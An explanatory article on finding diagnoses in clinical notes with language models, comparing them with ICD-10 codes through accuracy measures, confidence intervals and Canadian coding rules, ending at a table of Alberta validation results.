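# Finding diagnoses in clinical notes with language models: validation against reference standards and comparison with ICD-10 codes

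## Diagnoses in notes, codes and research labels

Case detection, which researchers who work with health records also call phenotyping, means deciding whether each patient in a group has a given condition. A health agency needs it to count the people with diabetes in a region, and a research team needs it to find a few thousand patients who have had a heart attack. Nobody can re-examine all of those people, so case detection relies on existing hospital records. For decades that has mostly meant diagnosis codes, the short standard labels that a hospital files after each stay. A newer approach uses a large language model, an AI system that generates text, to determine from doctors' and nurses' notes whether the patient has the condition.

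### One hospital stay, three records

Doreen Pike, an invented patient, is 71 and lives in a Canadian city. She takes metformin for type 2 diabetes, which she has had for nine years, and ramipril for high blood pressure, which she has had for about twenty. One night she wakes with a tight chest and an aching left arm. Blood tests and a heart tracing at the hospital point to a myocardial infarction (heart attack). Cardiologists open a blocked coronary artery with a stent, and she goes home on the fifth day.

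During those five days the staff write clinical notes, the free text in a patient's record. The triage nurse types "chest tightness since 0300, hx HTN, T2DM", where "hx HTN, T2DM" means a history of hypertension and type 2 diabetes. Ward nurses chart her blood pressure and glucose. The discharge summary opens with "NSTEMI, stent to LAD", meaning an infarction without ST elevation (a particular change on the heart tracing) and a stent in one of the main coronary arteries, and it ends with a list of drugs. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models with Human Expertise for Disease Detection*, worked with Alberta hospital records that had more than 60 types of document and an average of 178 notes per patient. Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, point out that notes hold medical information missing from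 the coded parts of the record, but also that templates and copy-and-paste have filled them with redundant material.

After Pike goes home, a coding specialist who has never met her reads her chart and translates it into ICD-10 codes. ICD-10 is the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, which the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced in 1992. *Implementation of ICD-10 in Canada* (Walker, Hennessy and colleagues, 2012) describes the format of a code as a letter, two digits, a decimal point and another digit. Many countries have made their own versions, and Canada's, ICD-10-CA, has extra codes for finer detail. A Canadian discharge record can hold up to 25 diagnoses. For each one, the coder adds a digit that marks, among other things, whether the condition arose after admission.

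Pike's coder enters I21.4 for the infarction and E11.9 for the diabetes. E11 stands for type 2 diabetes, and the final 9 means there are no complications. If the diabetes had damaged her kidneys, the last digit would have been 2, according to the NHS's *Chapter IV Endocrine, nutritional and metabolic diseases*, part of the ICD-10 text that Britain's health service publishes online. The coder enters nothing for hypertension. The NHS's *Chapter IX Diseases of the circulatory system* includes a coding hint, for the whole block of heart conditions that includes infarction, to add a code for hypertension "if desired", but national rules limit that choice to varying degrees.

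Her codes then become part of the administrative data, the coded records of every stay that hospitals and governments keep for funding, billing and planning. Researchers reuse these data heavily. Walker and colleagues explain that the data are ready to analyse, cover wide areas, capture most contacts with the health system and cost little, but that using them in research means assuming that they describe patients' diagnoses correctly. The codes also arrive late, so on the second day of her stay Pike has dozens of notes but no codes.

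The third record, a research label, exists only if someone reviews the chart for a study. Suppose that two years later a researcher studying heart attacks draws Pike's chart in a sample, reads it by a written protocol, and marks each condition as present or absent. All three of Pike's conditions are marked present. Unlike a coder, this reader does not assign billing codes. Mukherjee and colleagues, for example, asked a medical student and a radiology resident only to decide whether the text of notes documented each of 29 conditions. Researchers often use such labels as the reference standard, the answers they treat as correct when they score another method, but these labels can be wrong too.

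| Condition | Notes written during the stay | Codes after discharge | Research label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myocardial infarction | "NSTEMI", chest tightness, raised troponin, stent | I21.4 | Present |
| Diabetes | "T2DM", metformin, glucose readings | E11.9 | Present |
| Hypertension | "hx HTN", ramipril, mostly normal readings | None | Present |

### What counts as having the condition

A myocardial infarction is the death of heart muscle cells after too little blood has reached them for too long. Doctors cannot see this directly in a living patient, so they infer it. *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, written by Mills, Newby and colleagues (2026) for four heart societies, sets out the current international criteria. Doctors need evidence of acute injury to the heart muscle and at least one sign that poor blood supply caused it. The evidence of injury is a rise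 or fall in troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, with at least one value above the 99th percentile for the patient's sex. The sign of poor blood supply may be symptoms such as Pike's, changes on the heart tracing, or imaging findings. Troponin alone is not enough, because it also rises in heart failure, in sepsis and after hard exercise.

The same document sorts infarctions into three types. Pike's is primary because it began with a sudden problem in a coronary artery. In a secondary infarction, another illness, such as a very fast heartbeat, upsets the balance between how much oxygen the heart needs and how much it gets (European Society of Cardiology, 2026). A procedure-related infarction is a complication within 30 days of a heart operation or a procedure such as stenting. These criteria date from August 2026, so the labels in earlier studies are based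 on older versions.

For case detection, the date of the infarction matters as much as the diagnosis. ICD-10 treats an infarction as acute, coded under I21, for up to 28 days after it begins. A healed infarction is coded I25.2, old myocardial infarction. If Pike returns next year for a hip replacement, her notes will still mention the infarction, several times if staff copy her history forward, and a method that looks only for a mention of "MI" would count her as a new case. Some infarctions also go unnoticed when they happen. Mills and colleagues describe how a routine heart tracing or a scan for another reason can reveal one long afterwards, which is when the record first mentions it.

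Diabetes is a long-term condition in which blood glucose stays too high because the body makes too little insulin or responds poorly to it. Pan and colleagues cite the Canadian criteria as a glucose level of 11.1 mmol/L or a haemoglobin A1c of at least 6.5%. Haemoglobin A1c is a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months. Of the three conditions, diabetes perhaps leaves the clearest evidence in patient records, since most patients have a stated diagnosis, a regular blood test and a drug prescribed mainly for diabetes.

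Hypertension is persistently high blood pressure, but experts disagree about how high it must be. WHO's threshold is 140/90 mm Hg, where the upper figure is the pressure as the heart beats and the lower figure is the pressure between beats. For a clinical diagnosis, WHO requires readings at that level on two different days, according to Resolve to Save Lives' *Uncontrolled high blood pressure puts over a billion people at risk*. The national statistics in WHO's *Hypertension country profiles 2025* (2025) also count anyone who takes medication for hypertension. Hypertension Canada now sets its threshold at 130/80, lower than before. Its guideline describes the risk of heart disease and stroke as rising continuously with blood pressure, from an upper figure as low as 90, and presents a threshold as a convenience for clinics and public health. A person who consistently measures 134/84 and takes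 no medication therefore has hypertension by the Canadian definition but not by WHO's.

Pike's hypertension is also hard to identify because ramipril controls it, so most of her blood pressure readings on the ward are normal. Someone who relied on the readings alone would conclude that she does not have hypertension. Inferring hypertension from the drug list would be right for her but wrong for some other patients, because doctors also prescribe ramipril for heart failure and after infarctions. The clearest evidence is the three-letter abbreviation for hypertension in her triage note.

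### Asking a question instead of searching for a word

The oldest way to find such evidence by computer is keyword search. A program flags every patient whose notes contain the word "hypertension". If the staff wrote only "HTN", the search misses Pike. It also wrongly flags patients such as a man whose note reads "no history of hypertension" or a woman whose note mentions her father's hypertension. Programmers can add rules for abbreviations, negation and relatives. Careful rule sets can work well, but each condition needs its own, and staff write notes differently from one hospital to another.

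A supervised classifier replaces the handwritten rules with examples. People read a large set of notes and label each one as showing the condition or not. A program learns to match those labels as closely as it can, and can then classify new notes. The drawback is that people have to label notes again for every condition. Pan and colleagues count more than 9,000 recognised diseases and conclude that labelling notes for all of them is impractical.

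Developers first train a generative language model on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and then train it further to follow instructions. The model can then write a reply to whatever text it receives. To use it for case detection, a researcher puts the note and a question in a single message, called a prompt. In their prompt for diabetes, Pan and colleagues asked the model to "answer yes or no if you identify diabetes" and told it to look for high glucose, a stated diagnosis or anti-diabetic drugs. To look for a different condition, a researcher rewrites a few sentences. Clinical knowledge that a programmer would once have turned into rules is written in the prompt in ordinary English, so a doctor can read and challenge it.

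Researchers call this zero-shot prompting when the prompt contains no worked examples, and few-shot prompting when it contains a few. *LLM-MINE* (2026), a method for finding signs of Alzheimer's disease and related dementias in notes, uses both. It also requires the model to choose from a fixed list of findings or answer "none", so that a computer can tabulate the output. Researchers often combine the older and newer techniques. For example, keywords may select the sentences that the language model receives.

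Language models are appealing because they can make connections that a keyword search cannot. A model may read "T2DM" as diabetes, disregard the father's hypertension, and infer diabetes from metformin and repeated high glucose readings in a note that never names the disease. But these inferences can be wrong. Doctors sometimes prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal disorder, and a model that infers diabetes from the drug will be wrong about those patients, in an answer that reads as fluently as a correct one.

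### What people do with the answers

Disease surveillance is the most direct use for diagnoses found in notes. Public health agencies track how many people have a condition and how many develop it each month or year, and use these counts to plan services. Because codes are assigned only after discharge, a method that works from notes could in principle provide the counts sooner. A count of new infarctions has to exclude old ones, while a count of people with diabetes should include everyone who has it, even if they came to hospital for another reason.

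Case detection also determines who enters a study. A trial or records-based study sets inclusion and exclusion criteria, such as adults with a first infarction and no diabetes, and someone must find the patients who meet them. *SHREC* (Pungitore, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of work as time-intensive because it still depends on people reviewing data by hand, and proposes using language models for the repetitive part of the reading. Pike belongs in a study of people with both diabetes and infarction. She also belongs in a study of infarction in people with hypertension, but a search of the codes for that study would miss her.

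In drug safety research, the condition is usually the outcome. To learn whether a painkiller raises the risk of a heart attack, researchers compare people who took it with similar people who did not, and count the heart attacks in each group after treatment began. The date is critical here too, because if the method reports a heart attack from five years before treatment as new, it looks like harm from the drug.

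Risk adjustment means allowing for how sick patients already were when comparing hospitals. A hospital that admits frailer people will see more deaths even if its care is excellent, so analysts first estimate each patient's burden of disease. A common tool is the Charlson score, originally developed to predict whether medical patients would survive a year. Walker and colleagues describe the score as the sum of a patient's weights for 17 conditions. The list includes diabetes but not hypertension, so the missing hypertension code doesn't change Pike's Charlson score. It would matter with the Elixhauser index, a longer list that includes hypertension.

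Suppose a language model processes Pike's notes and marks all three conditions as present, while her codes include only two. The model does better than the codes for her, but so would a model that marked all three as present in every patient. To distinguish an accurate model from one like that, researchers need many patients, including plenty without the conditions, and a reliable label for each patient. They also need to score the codes against the same labels, because hospitals already produce codes for every stay and a new method is worth adopting only if it improves on them.

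## How detection accuracy is measured

Suppose a research team has reliable labels for 1,000 hospital patients, 200 of whom have diabetes. The team runs a detection method on the patients' records, which flags 300 people as diabetic. According to the labels, 180 of these patients have diabetes and 120 do not. Of the 700 people the method does not flag, 20 have diabetes.

| | Diabetes | No diabetes | Total |
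|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 true positives (TP) | 120 false positives (FP) | 300 |
| Not flagged | 20 false negatives (FN) | 680 true negatives (TN) | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Four standard measures come from this table. Each divides a correct count by the total of its row or column.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of patients with the condition whom the method finds | TP / (TP + FN) | 180/200 = 90% |
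| Specificity | Share of patients without the condition whom the method leaves out | TN / (TN + FP) | 680/800 = 85% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision | Share of flagged patients who have the condition | TP / (TP + FP) | 180/300 = 60% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | Share of unflagged patients who do not have the condition | TN / (TN + FN) | 680/700 = 97% |

Overall accuracy, the share of all patients whom the method classifies correctly, is 86% here. It is a poor guide, because a method that never flagged anyone would still be 80% accurate. None of the four measures is enough by itself. For example, a method that flagged everyone would have a sensitivity of 100%, and only its specificity of 0% and PPV of 20% would reveal the problem.

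Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that sensitivity and specificity start from the patient's true condition, but someone using a method knows only its answer, which is the starting point for PPV and NPV. A team that recruits from a list of flagged patients therefore cares first about PPV, which lets them estimate how many of those patients don't have the diagnosis.

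### The effect of prevalence

Sensitivity is calculated only from patients with diabetes, and specificity only from those without. PPV is calculated from both groups, so it depends on prevalence, the share of all patients who have the condition. Prevalence is 20% in the table.

The dependence is easy to derive. Write p for prevalence, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. A share p of the patients have the condition and the method flags a share Se of them, so true positives make up p × Se of the whole group. The other patients make up 1 − p, and the method wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of them, so false positives make up (1 − p) × (1 − Sp). PPV is the true positives divided by everyone flagged, and the same reasoning gives NPV:

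PPV = p × Se / [p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)]

NPV = (1 − p) × Sp / [(1 − p) × Sp + p × (1 − Se)]

These apply Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a flag given the disease into the probability of the disease given a flag. With the table's figures, PPV is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.12), or 60%, as before.

Two real detectors show how much prevalence can matter. Pan and colleagues tested a language model and ICD-10 codes on heart patients in Alberta, 27.7% of whom had diabetes. The two methods were almost equally sensitive but differed in specificity. The study also used the codes to help build its reference standard, which makes them look more accurate than they are. Diabetes is much rarer outside heart units. In *Methods for identifying 30 chronic conditions*, Tonelli, Wiebe and colleagues (2015) used health service records to estimate that 8.8% of adults in Edmonton had it. The table below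 applies the two formulas to the Alberta group and to a hypothetical population with 8% prevalence.

| | Language model | ICD-10 codes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.0% | 91.2% |
| Specificity | 85.5% | 97.9% |
| PPV where 27.7% have diabetes | 71% | 94% |
| PPV where 8% have diabetes | 35% | 79% |
| NPV where 27.7% have diabetes | 96% | 97% |
| NPV where 8% have diabetes | 99% | 99% |

Among 1,000 people in the second population, 80 have diabetes and the language model finds 73 of them. It also wrongly flags 133 of the other 920 people (14.5%). Nearly two-thirds of its flags are therefore wrong, even though its sensitivity and specificity are the same as in the heart patients. The codes also find 73 of the 80 but wrongly flag only 19 people.

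The positive likelihood ratio, Se / (1 − Sp), is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that a patient has the condition. It is about 6 for the language model and 43 for the codes. A factor of 6 may be enough for a common condition, but if the initial probability is 8%, a flag raises it only to about 35%.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new population, which may not be true. Pan and colleagues expected codes to be more sensitive in their heart patients than elsewhere, because the conditions they studied were directly relevant to the hospital visit. Even so, a PPV from one setting needs recalculating before anyone relies on it in another. For example, *Validity of algorithms for identifying five chronic conditions in MedicineInsight* sampled only patients aged 40 and over from an Australian general practice database. The conditions were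 about twice as common in these patients as in the whole database, so the study's PPVs were probably higher than the same algorithms would achieve across all ages.

### F1 and Youden's index

Researchers who compare many methods often want one number for each. In machine learning the usual choice is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

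For the 1,000 patients above, F1 is 360/500, or 0.72. Because F1 is a harmonic mean, it stays close to the lower of sensitivity and PPV. The method that flags everyone has a sensitivity of 100% and a PPV of 20%. The arithmetic mean of the two is 60%, but F1 is 0.33.

True negatives do not appear in the second form of the equation. If the team added another 1,000 people without diabetes and the method correctly excluded them all, specificity would rise from 85% to 93% but F1 would stay at 0.72. Leaving out true negatives is useful when they can't be counted, as in a search for every mention of diabetes in a text, where there is no sensible count of the places that don't mention it. But patients without diabetes are easy to count, and the method must exclude them correctly as well as find the patients who have it.

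Van Calster and colleagues also point out that swapping the two labels changes F1. For the same table, F1 is 0.91 when it measures how well the method finds people *without* diabetes. They assessed 32 performance measures on whether each one rewards correct probabilities, and whether it either leaves out the consequences of errors or weighs them properly. F1 was the only measure that failed both criteria. F1 also changes with prevalence because it includes PPV. The language model's F1 for diabetes is 0.80 in the heart patients and would be 0.51 in the population with 8% prevalence.

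Youden's index uses all four counts:

Youden's index = sensitivity + specificity − 1

The index is 0.75 for the worked example, 0.77 for the language model and 0.89 for the codes. A perfect method scores 1, while a method that flags everyone, no one, or patients at random scores 0. The index does not depend on prevalence as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

Youden's index gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same value as a percentage point of specificity, which Van Calster and colleagues say is almost never right in medicine. Where 8% of people have the condition, there are 11.5 people without it for every person with it, so one missed patient lowers the index as much as 11.5 false positives. That might suit an agency screening for a dangerous disease, but it would not suit a drug study that needs a list of heart attacks with few false positives. Van Calster and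 colleagues recommend measures such as net benefit, which is the share of people who are true positives minus a weighted share who are false positives. The user has to choose the weight, and so has to state how many false positives one found case is worth.

### Confidence intervals

All of these figures come from a sample, and another sample would give slightly different ones. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a procedure that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. Let q be the observed proportion, n the number of patients in its denominator, and z = 1.96. The textbook interval, which relies on a normal approximation, is:

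q ± z × √[q(1 − q)/n]

For a sensitivity of 180 out of 200, the normal approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 85.8% to 94.2%. The approximation is unreliable in small samples and near 0% or 100%. For 9 patients found out of 10, it gives a range of 71% to 109%, and when every answer is right, the interval has zero width. *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy*, a study of eosinophilic esophagitis, an inflammatory disease of the gullet, lists a PPV of 1.0 for one of its methods with an interval of 1.0 to 1.0, although no finite sample can justify that much certainty.

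The Wilson interval, which *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) gives for accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, avoids both problems:

{q + z²/2n ± z × √[q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²]} / (1 + z²/n)

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), which argues against the normal approximation for small tests of language models, notes that the Wilson interval is not centred on the observed proportion. The shift keeps the interval between 0% and 100% and stops it from shrinking to zero width when the observed proportion is 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval is 85.1% to 93.4% for 180 out of 200, 60% to 98% for 9 out of 10, and 88% to 100% for 27 correct flags out of 27.

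Sensitivity is calculated only from patients who have the condition, so its denominator n is smaller than the study's total sample. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with 2,000 texts, 300 of which contain what the researchers are looking for. The Wilson interval for the share of those 300 that were found is 83.8% to 91.2%, more than seven points wide. The same check casts doubt on the intervals that Pan and colleagues report. They give 90.0% to 91.1% for the language model's sensitivity for diabetes, but the Wilson formula gives 88.9% to 92.7% for the 854 patients with diabetes in their study.

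Sensitivity is harder to estimate when a condition is rare. Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues (2024), in *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms*, consider a disease that 2% of patients have. A random sample of 500 charts would contain about ten cases, so about 490 of the reviews would add nothing to the estimate of sensitivity. Researchers therefore often review equal numbers of flagged and unflagged patients, which is more efficient but distorts the estimate unless they correct for the sampling.

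In one example, an algorithm flags 100 patients and leaves 1,000 unflagged, and reviewers read 50 charts from each group. They confirm 49 of the 50 flags and find 3 missed cases among the 50 unflagged patients. Based on the reviewed charts alone, sensitivity is 49/52, or 94%. But the 50 unflagged charts were drawn from 1,000 patients, so the 3 missed cases imply about 60 in the full group, while the 49 confirmed flags imply about 98 true positives among the 100 flagged patients. The corrected sensitivity is 98/158, or 62%. PPV and NPV need no correction because the reviewers sampled at random within each group. Some studies review only flagged patients, so they can estimate PPV but not sensitivity, specificity or NPV.

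### Comparing two methods on the same patients

Studies that compare a language model with codes usually test both on the same patients. Roldán-Nofuentes (2020), in *Compbdt*, calls this paired design the most efficient, because differences between patients affect both methods alike. Because the results are paired, comparing two separate confidence intervals is the wrong way to judge the difference between the methods.

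Suppose method A finds 180 of 200 patients with diabetes and method B finds 188. Their Wilson intervals, 85.1% to 93.4% and 89.8% to 96.5%, overlap, and a reader might conclude that the study can't separate them. What matters is how often the two methods disagree. Patients whom both find, or whom both miss, give no information about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the others. If b patients are found by A alone and c by B alone, the statistic is:

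(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. If A alone finds 2 patients and B alone finds 10, the statistic is 49/12, or 4.1, and B is significantly more sensitive. If A alone finds 12 and B alone finds 20, the statistic is 49/32, or 1.5, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The sensitivities are 90% and 94% in both cases, so readers can run the test only if authors also publish the number of disagreements.

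Roldán-Nofuentes applies the test to an older study of 871 people, all of whom had an X-ray of the coronary arteries as the reference standard. Among the 608 people with coronary artery disease, only an exercise test was positive in 29 and only a history of chest pain was positive in 81. The statistic is 23.6, strong evidence that the chest pain history was more sensitive. Among the 263 people without the disease, only the exercise test was wrongly positive in 46 and only the history in 44. The statistic for this group is 0.01, so the study gives no evidence that the two differ in specificity.

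McNemar's test does not work for PPV because each method flags a different set of patients, so the two PPVs have different denominators. Roldán-Nofuentes uses a separate paired test for predictive values. For F1, researchers can resample the patients many times, recalculate both scores each time and see how much the difference varies. The eosinophilic esophagitis study did something similar. The F1 for the language model's own diagnosis was 0.05 lower than the F1 for the codes, with an interval from 0.16 lower to 0.05 higher, so it is unclear which was better.

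### Scoring by mention, note or patient

The counts in a two-by-two table can be of patients, notes or separate mentions within notes, and the choice can change the result a great deal. In *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Bai, Cui and Finkelstein (2026) scored the same output in two ways. They asked two downloadable models, Llama 3.3-70B and gpt-oss-120B, to list heart and lung symptoms, such as cough or breathlessness, with their ICD-10 codes. A nurse and a clinical informatician had labelled the notes, which came from a public collection of sample transcripts.

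The authors developed their instructions on 93 notes, all containing such symptoms. With a simple instruction, Llama had a recall of 0.92 but a precision of only 0.38, because it also listed diagnoses, symptoms of other organs and things it had inferred. The authors then told it to report only what the note stated, split the work into two steps and deleted answers containing words such as "possible" or "implied". Precision rose to 0.86 and recall to 0.94.

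The final test used 500 notes from many areas of medicine, only 69 of which contained a heart or lung symptom. The authors first scored each note separately and averaged the results, counting a note as a perfect match if it had no such symptom and the model listed none. They then pooled the symptoms from all the notes and calculated one set of scores from the totals.

| F1 for finding symptoms | Llama 3.3-70B | gpt-oss-120B |
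|---|---|---|
| Average over all 500 notes | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Average over the 69 notes with symptoms | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Pooled over all symptoms | 0.73 | 0.88 |

The 431 notes without symptoms explain most of the gap. A program that never listed any symptoms would score 0.86 on the first row. Averaging across notes also dilutes false positives. Llama's pooled precision of 0.63 implies roughly 45 false symptoms alongside about 80 correct ones, but the false ones fell in a small share of the notes and barely moved the average. The pooled figures, which Bai and colleagues call the more conservative estimate, are also the relevant ones for judging how many of the listed symptoms are real.

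Measured accuracy also depends on how much of each code has to match. Bai and colleagues compared only the first three characters. In one note, the model coded extra heartbeats as R00.1, the code for a slow heartbeat. They counted this clinically wrong answer as correct because the right code also begins with R00.

Sensitivity is usually lower when scored by mention than by note, because a note may mention a disease several times and scoring by note requires a method to catch only one of those mentions. *Natural language processing for the assessment of cardiovascular disease comorbidities*, which studied an older, rule-based type of system, reports both. For diabetes of unspecified type, sensitivity was 100% by note and 88% by sentence. For myocardial infarction, it was 83% by note and 86% by sentence, but the note-level interval ran from 61% to 95%, so the reversal may be due to chance.

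Case detection needs an answer for each patient, and errors on single notes accumulate across a patient's record. Suppose a method has a specificity of 99% for single notes, and one "yes" is enough to flag the patient. Over 178 notes, the average in the Alberta records, a patient without the condition would have an 83% chance of at least one false "yes" if the errors were independent, so specificity by patient would be 17%. Real errors tend to cluster because staff copy the same misleading sentence from note to note, so the drop in specificity would probably be smaller. Sensitivity increases with the number of notes that mention the condition. A method that catches only half of such notes would find 97% of patients who have five of them.

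Clustering also affects confidence intervals, because the formulas above assume independent cases. A hundred notes from ten patients carry less information than a hundred notes from a hundred patients. In one example, *Performance metrics in machine learning* accounts for this by resampling whole participants 10,000 times and recalculating the score each time.

### The 70% convention

Researchers who validate diagnosis codes use 70% as a rule of thumb for acceptable accuracy. Tonelli and colleagues searched for published algorithms for 40 long-term conditions, where an algorithm is a rule such as "one hospital stay or two doctor's claims with a diabetes code within two years". They rated an algorithm as highly valid if its sensitivity and PPV were both at least 70%, and as moderately valid if only its PPV was. Sixteen conditions had a highly valid algorithm, including diabetes, hypertension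 and myocardial infarction, and 14 had a moderately valid one. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2024) used the same threshold in *Validated Administrative Data-Based ICD-10 Algorithms for Chronic Conditions*, a review of 61 studies, and counted 30 with highly valid algorithms. Others apply the threshold to PPV alone. In *Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement*, 22 of 23 conditions had a PPV of at least 70%.

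The PPV threshold comes from earlier validation studies and reflects custom more than a calculation of what any particular use requires. The moderate tier has no lower limit on sensitivity, so an algorithm that misses nine patients in ten could qualify. The rule also does not account for sampling error. The language model's PPV for diabetes in the Alberta study was 70.5%, just over the threshold, but its Wilson interval runs from about 68% to 73%. In a population where 8% have diabetes, the same model's PPV would be far below the threshold.

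Tonelli and colleagues deliberately left out specificity and NPV because both are generally above 90% in studies of chronic disease in the general population. This is reasonable for uncommon conditions, where a high PPV requires high specificity. At a prevalence of 8%, for example, a method with 91% sensitivity needs a specificity of nearly 97% to reach a PPV of 70%. The reasoning fails when most patients have the condition, because PPV can then be high even if specificity is low. In the Alberta study, 65.9% of the heart patients had hypertension, so flagging every patient would have given a PPV of 65.9%. The language model identified 94.3% of the patients who had hypertension, and its PPV was 72.2%, which makes it highly valid under the convention. But its specificity was 32.6%, so it wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the patients without hypertension.

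## ICD-10 codes as a way of finding cases, and how much they miss

Before a researcher can find a patient by diagnosis code, a doctor has to document the condition, a coder has to decide whether the rules call for coding it, and someone has to define which codes count and how many records must contain one. Some patients are missed at each step. Among hospital patients in Alberta between 2017 and 2022, the codes missed seven in ten patients with hypertension but only one in ten with diabetes, and the coding rules explain much of the difference.

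### From the doctor's notes to the code

The Canadian Institute for Health Information (CIHI) keeps the national database of hospital stays and writes the rules for coders. Under its *Canadian Coding Standards for ICD-10-CA and CCI* (2004), coders use laboratory, X-ray and pathology results only to add detail to a condition that a physician has already documented. If the physician writes that a patient broke the neck of the femur and the X-ray report locates the break at its base, the coder uses the more precise code. If a urine culture grows bacteria but the physician's notes don't mention an infection, the coder doesn't record one. By the same rule, a week of high glucose readings does not produce a diabetes code unless a physician has documented diabetes.

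Two worked examples in the 2004 standards show how much coding depends on the notes. In both, a patient is admitted with heart failure and lung disease, a laboratory report shows low potassium, and staff treat it. One patient stays an extra 24 hours for the treatment and the progress notes explain why, so the coder must record the low potassium. The other recovers after a single dose and the notes never mention the low potassium, so the code is optional.

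Uncertain diagnoses have their own coding rules. If the final diagnosis for a hospital stay is "Chest pain. Query MI", the coder enters chest pain as the main diagnosis and adds I21.9, the code for an unspecified acute myocardial infarction, with the prefix Q. A program that searches for I21 and ignores the prefix would count this patient as having had a heart attack. If the doctors ruled out an infarction, the coder uses Z03.4, for observation of a suspected infarction, and the search would not count the patient.

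### Mandatory and optional codes

Each diagnosis in a Canadian record carries a "diagnosis type", which shows how much the condition mattered during the stay. Type M marks the one diagnosis most responsible for the stay. CIHI's *Assigning Diagnosis Types to DAD Abstracts* (2022) reserves type 1, for conditions present on admission, and type 2, for those that arose later, for conditions that meet at least one of three criteria:

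- The condition requires treatment beyond maintenance of what the patient already had.
- It lengthens the stay by at least 24 hours.
- It significantly affects the treatment the patient receives.

A condition that meets none of them is type 3, and coding it is optional unless a specific rule requires it. A change in drug dose alone does not meet the criteria. In one of the 2004 examples, a man with a long-standing irregular heartbeat comes in for a hernia repair. The irregular heartbeat counts as type 1 because a cardiologist has to see him and he spends 24 hours under close monitoring in intensive care. In another, a man with an infarction also has knee arthritis. The staff X-ray the knee but do not treat it, so the coder may leave the arthritis out.

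A checklist from the coders' professional association, the Canadian Health Information Management Association (CHIMA, 2023), also tells coders not to code every condition in a patient's medical history, and to assign optional codes only when their province or hospital asks for them. It gives diabetes as an example of an exception. CIHI's *Coding direction*, a bulletin on diabetes with kidney failure, confirms that a diabetes code is mandatory whenever the condition is documented, however little it affected the stay.

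These rules explain Doreen Pike's codes. Her infarction was the reason for the stay, so it is type M. Her diabetes and hypertension needed only her usual metformin and ramipril, but the coder had to record the diabetes and could leave out the hypertension. Even a higher dose of ramipril would not by itself have made the hypertension code mandatory. Researchers would call the missing hypertension code undercoding, because the chart documents a condition that the codes omit, but the coder made no mistake.

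CIHI (2024) plans to remove optional coding from the standards, but the new edition has been postponed to the 2027–2028 fiscal year, according to *Upcoming plans for Clinical Administrative Databases, Case Mix, and Classifications and Terminologies*. CIHI has also stopped updating ICD-10-CA while it assesses whether Canada is ready for ICD-11. Without optional codes, coding would probably vary less between hospitals, but the codes would miss even more cases of hypertension unless CIHI makes coding it mandatory.

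### From codes to a case definition

To find cases in coded records, a researcher needs a list of codes that count as the condition. *Coding Algorithms for Defining Comorbidities in ICD-9-CM and ICD-10 Administrative Data* (Quan, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) provides lists for the conditions in the Charlson and Elixhauser indices, and many later studies use them. Its ICD-10 list for myocardial infarction contains I21 (acute infarction), I22 (a further infarction soon after the first) and I25.2 (old infarction).

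A case definition also sets the number and kind of records in which a code must appear, and the period to search. Tonelli and colleagues used these definitions for adults in Edmonton:

| Condition | ICD-10 codes | Records required |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | E10–E14 | One hospital stay, or two doctors' claims within two years |
| Hypertension | I10–I13, I15 | One hospital stay, or two doctors' claims within two years |
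| Myocardial infarction | I21–I22 | One hospital stay |

A doctor's claim is a bill to the provincial health plan. Requiring two claims reduces the chance that a healthy person is counted as a case because of one provisional or mistaken diagnosis. The definitions also differ in how long a diagnosis lasts. Tonelli and colleagues treated all three of these conditions as permanent from the first qualifying record, but considered depression over if two years passed without another qualifying record.

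The choice of records can matter more than the choice of codes. Hospital stays and doctors' claims together identified hypertension in 22.8% of the Edmonton adults, but hospital stays alone identified it in 7.8%. The share identified with diabetes fell from 8.8% to 3.1%. Many of the people missed had not been in hospital, since family doctors treat most hypertension and diabetes. To measure how much the hospital codes themselves miss, researchers have to compare codes with charts among hospital patients only.

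### Three groups of patients in Alberta

*Assessing the validity of ICD-10 administrative data in coding comorbidities* (2025) made that comparison at three points over two decades. It covers adults who left teaching hospitals in Alberta: 4,008 in the first half of 2003, 3,045 in the first half of 2015, and 9,024 between January 2017 and June 2022 (the paper's "2022 cohort"). The supplement (Pan, 2025) gives the 2015 total as 3,011 instead of 3,045.

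Registered nurses with at least three years of clinical experience read the record of each stay, including discharge summaries, consultation reports and daily progress notes. They followed a written protocol to mark each of 17 conditions as present or absent, and generally agreed well with each other. The researchers then applied the 2005 code lists to all the diagnoses in each patient's discharge record and used the nurses' answers as the reference standard.

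| | 2003 | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension: sensitivity | 68.8% | 52.5% | 29.5% |
| Hypertension: specificity | 97.8% | 98.1% | 97.5% |
| Hypertension: PPV | 93.1% | 96.3% | 90.5% |
| Infarction: sensitivity | 62.0% | 26.3% | 39.8% |
| Infarction: specificity | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Infarction: PPV | 93.0% | 94.0% | 87.6% |
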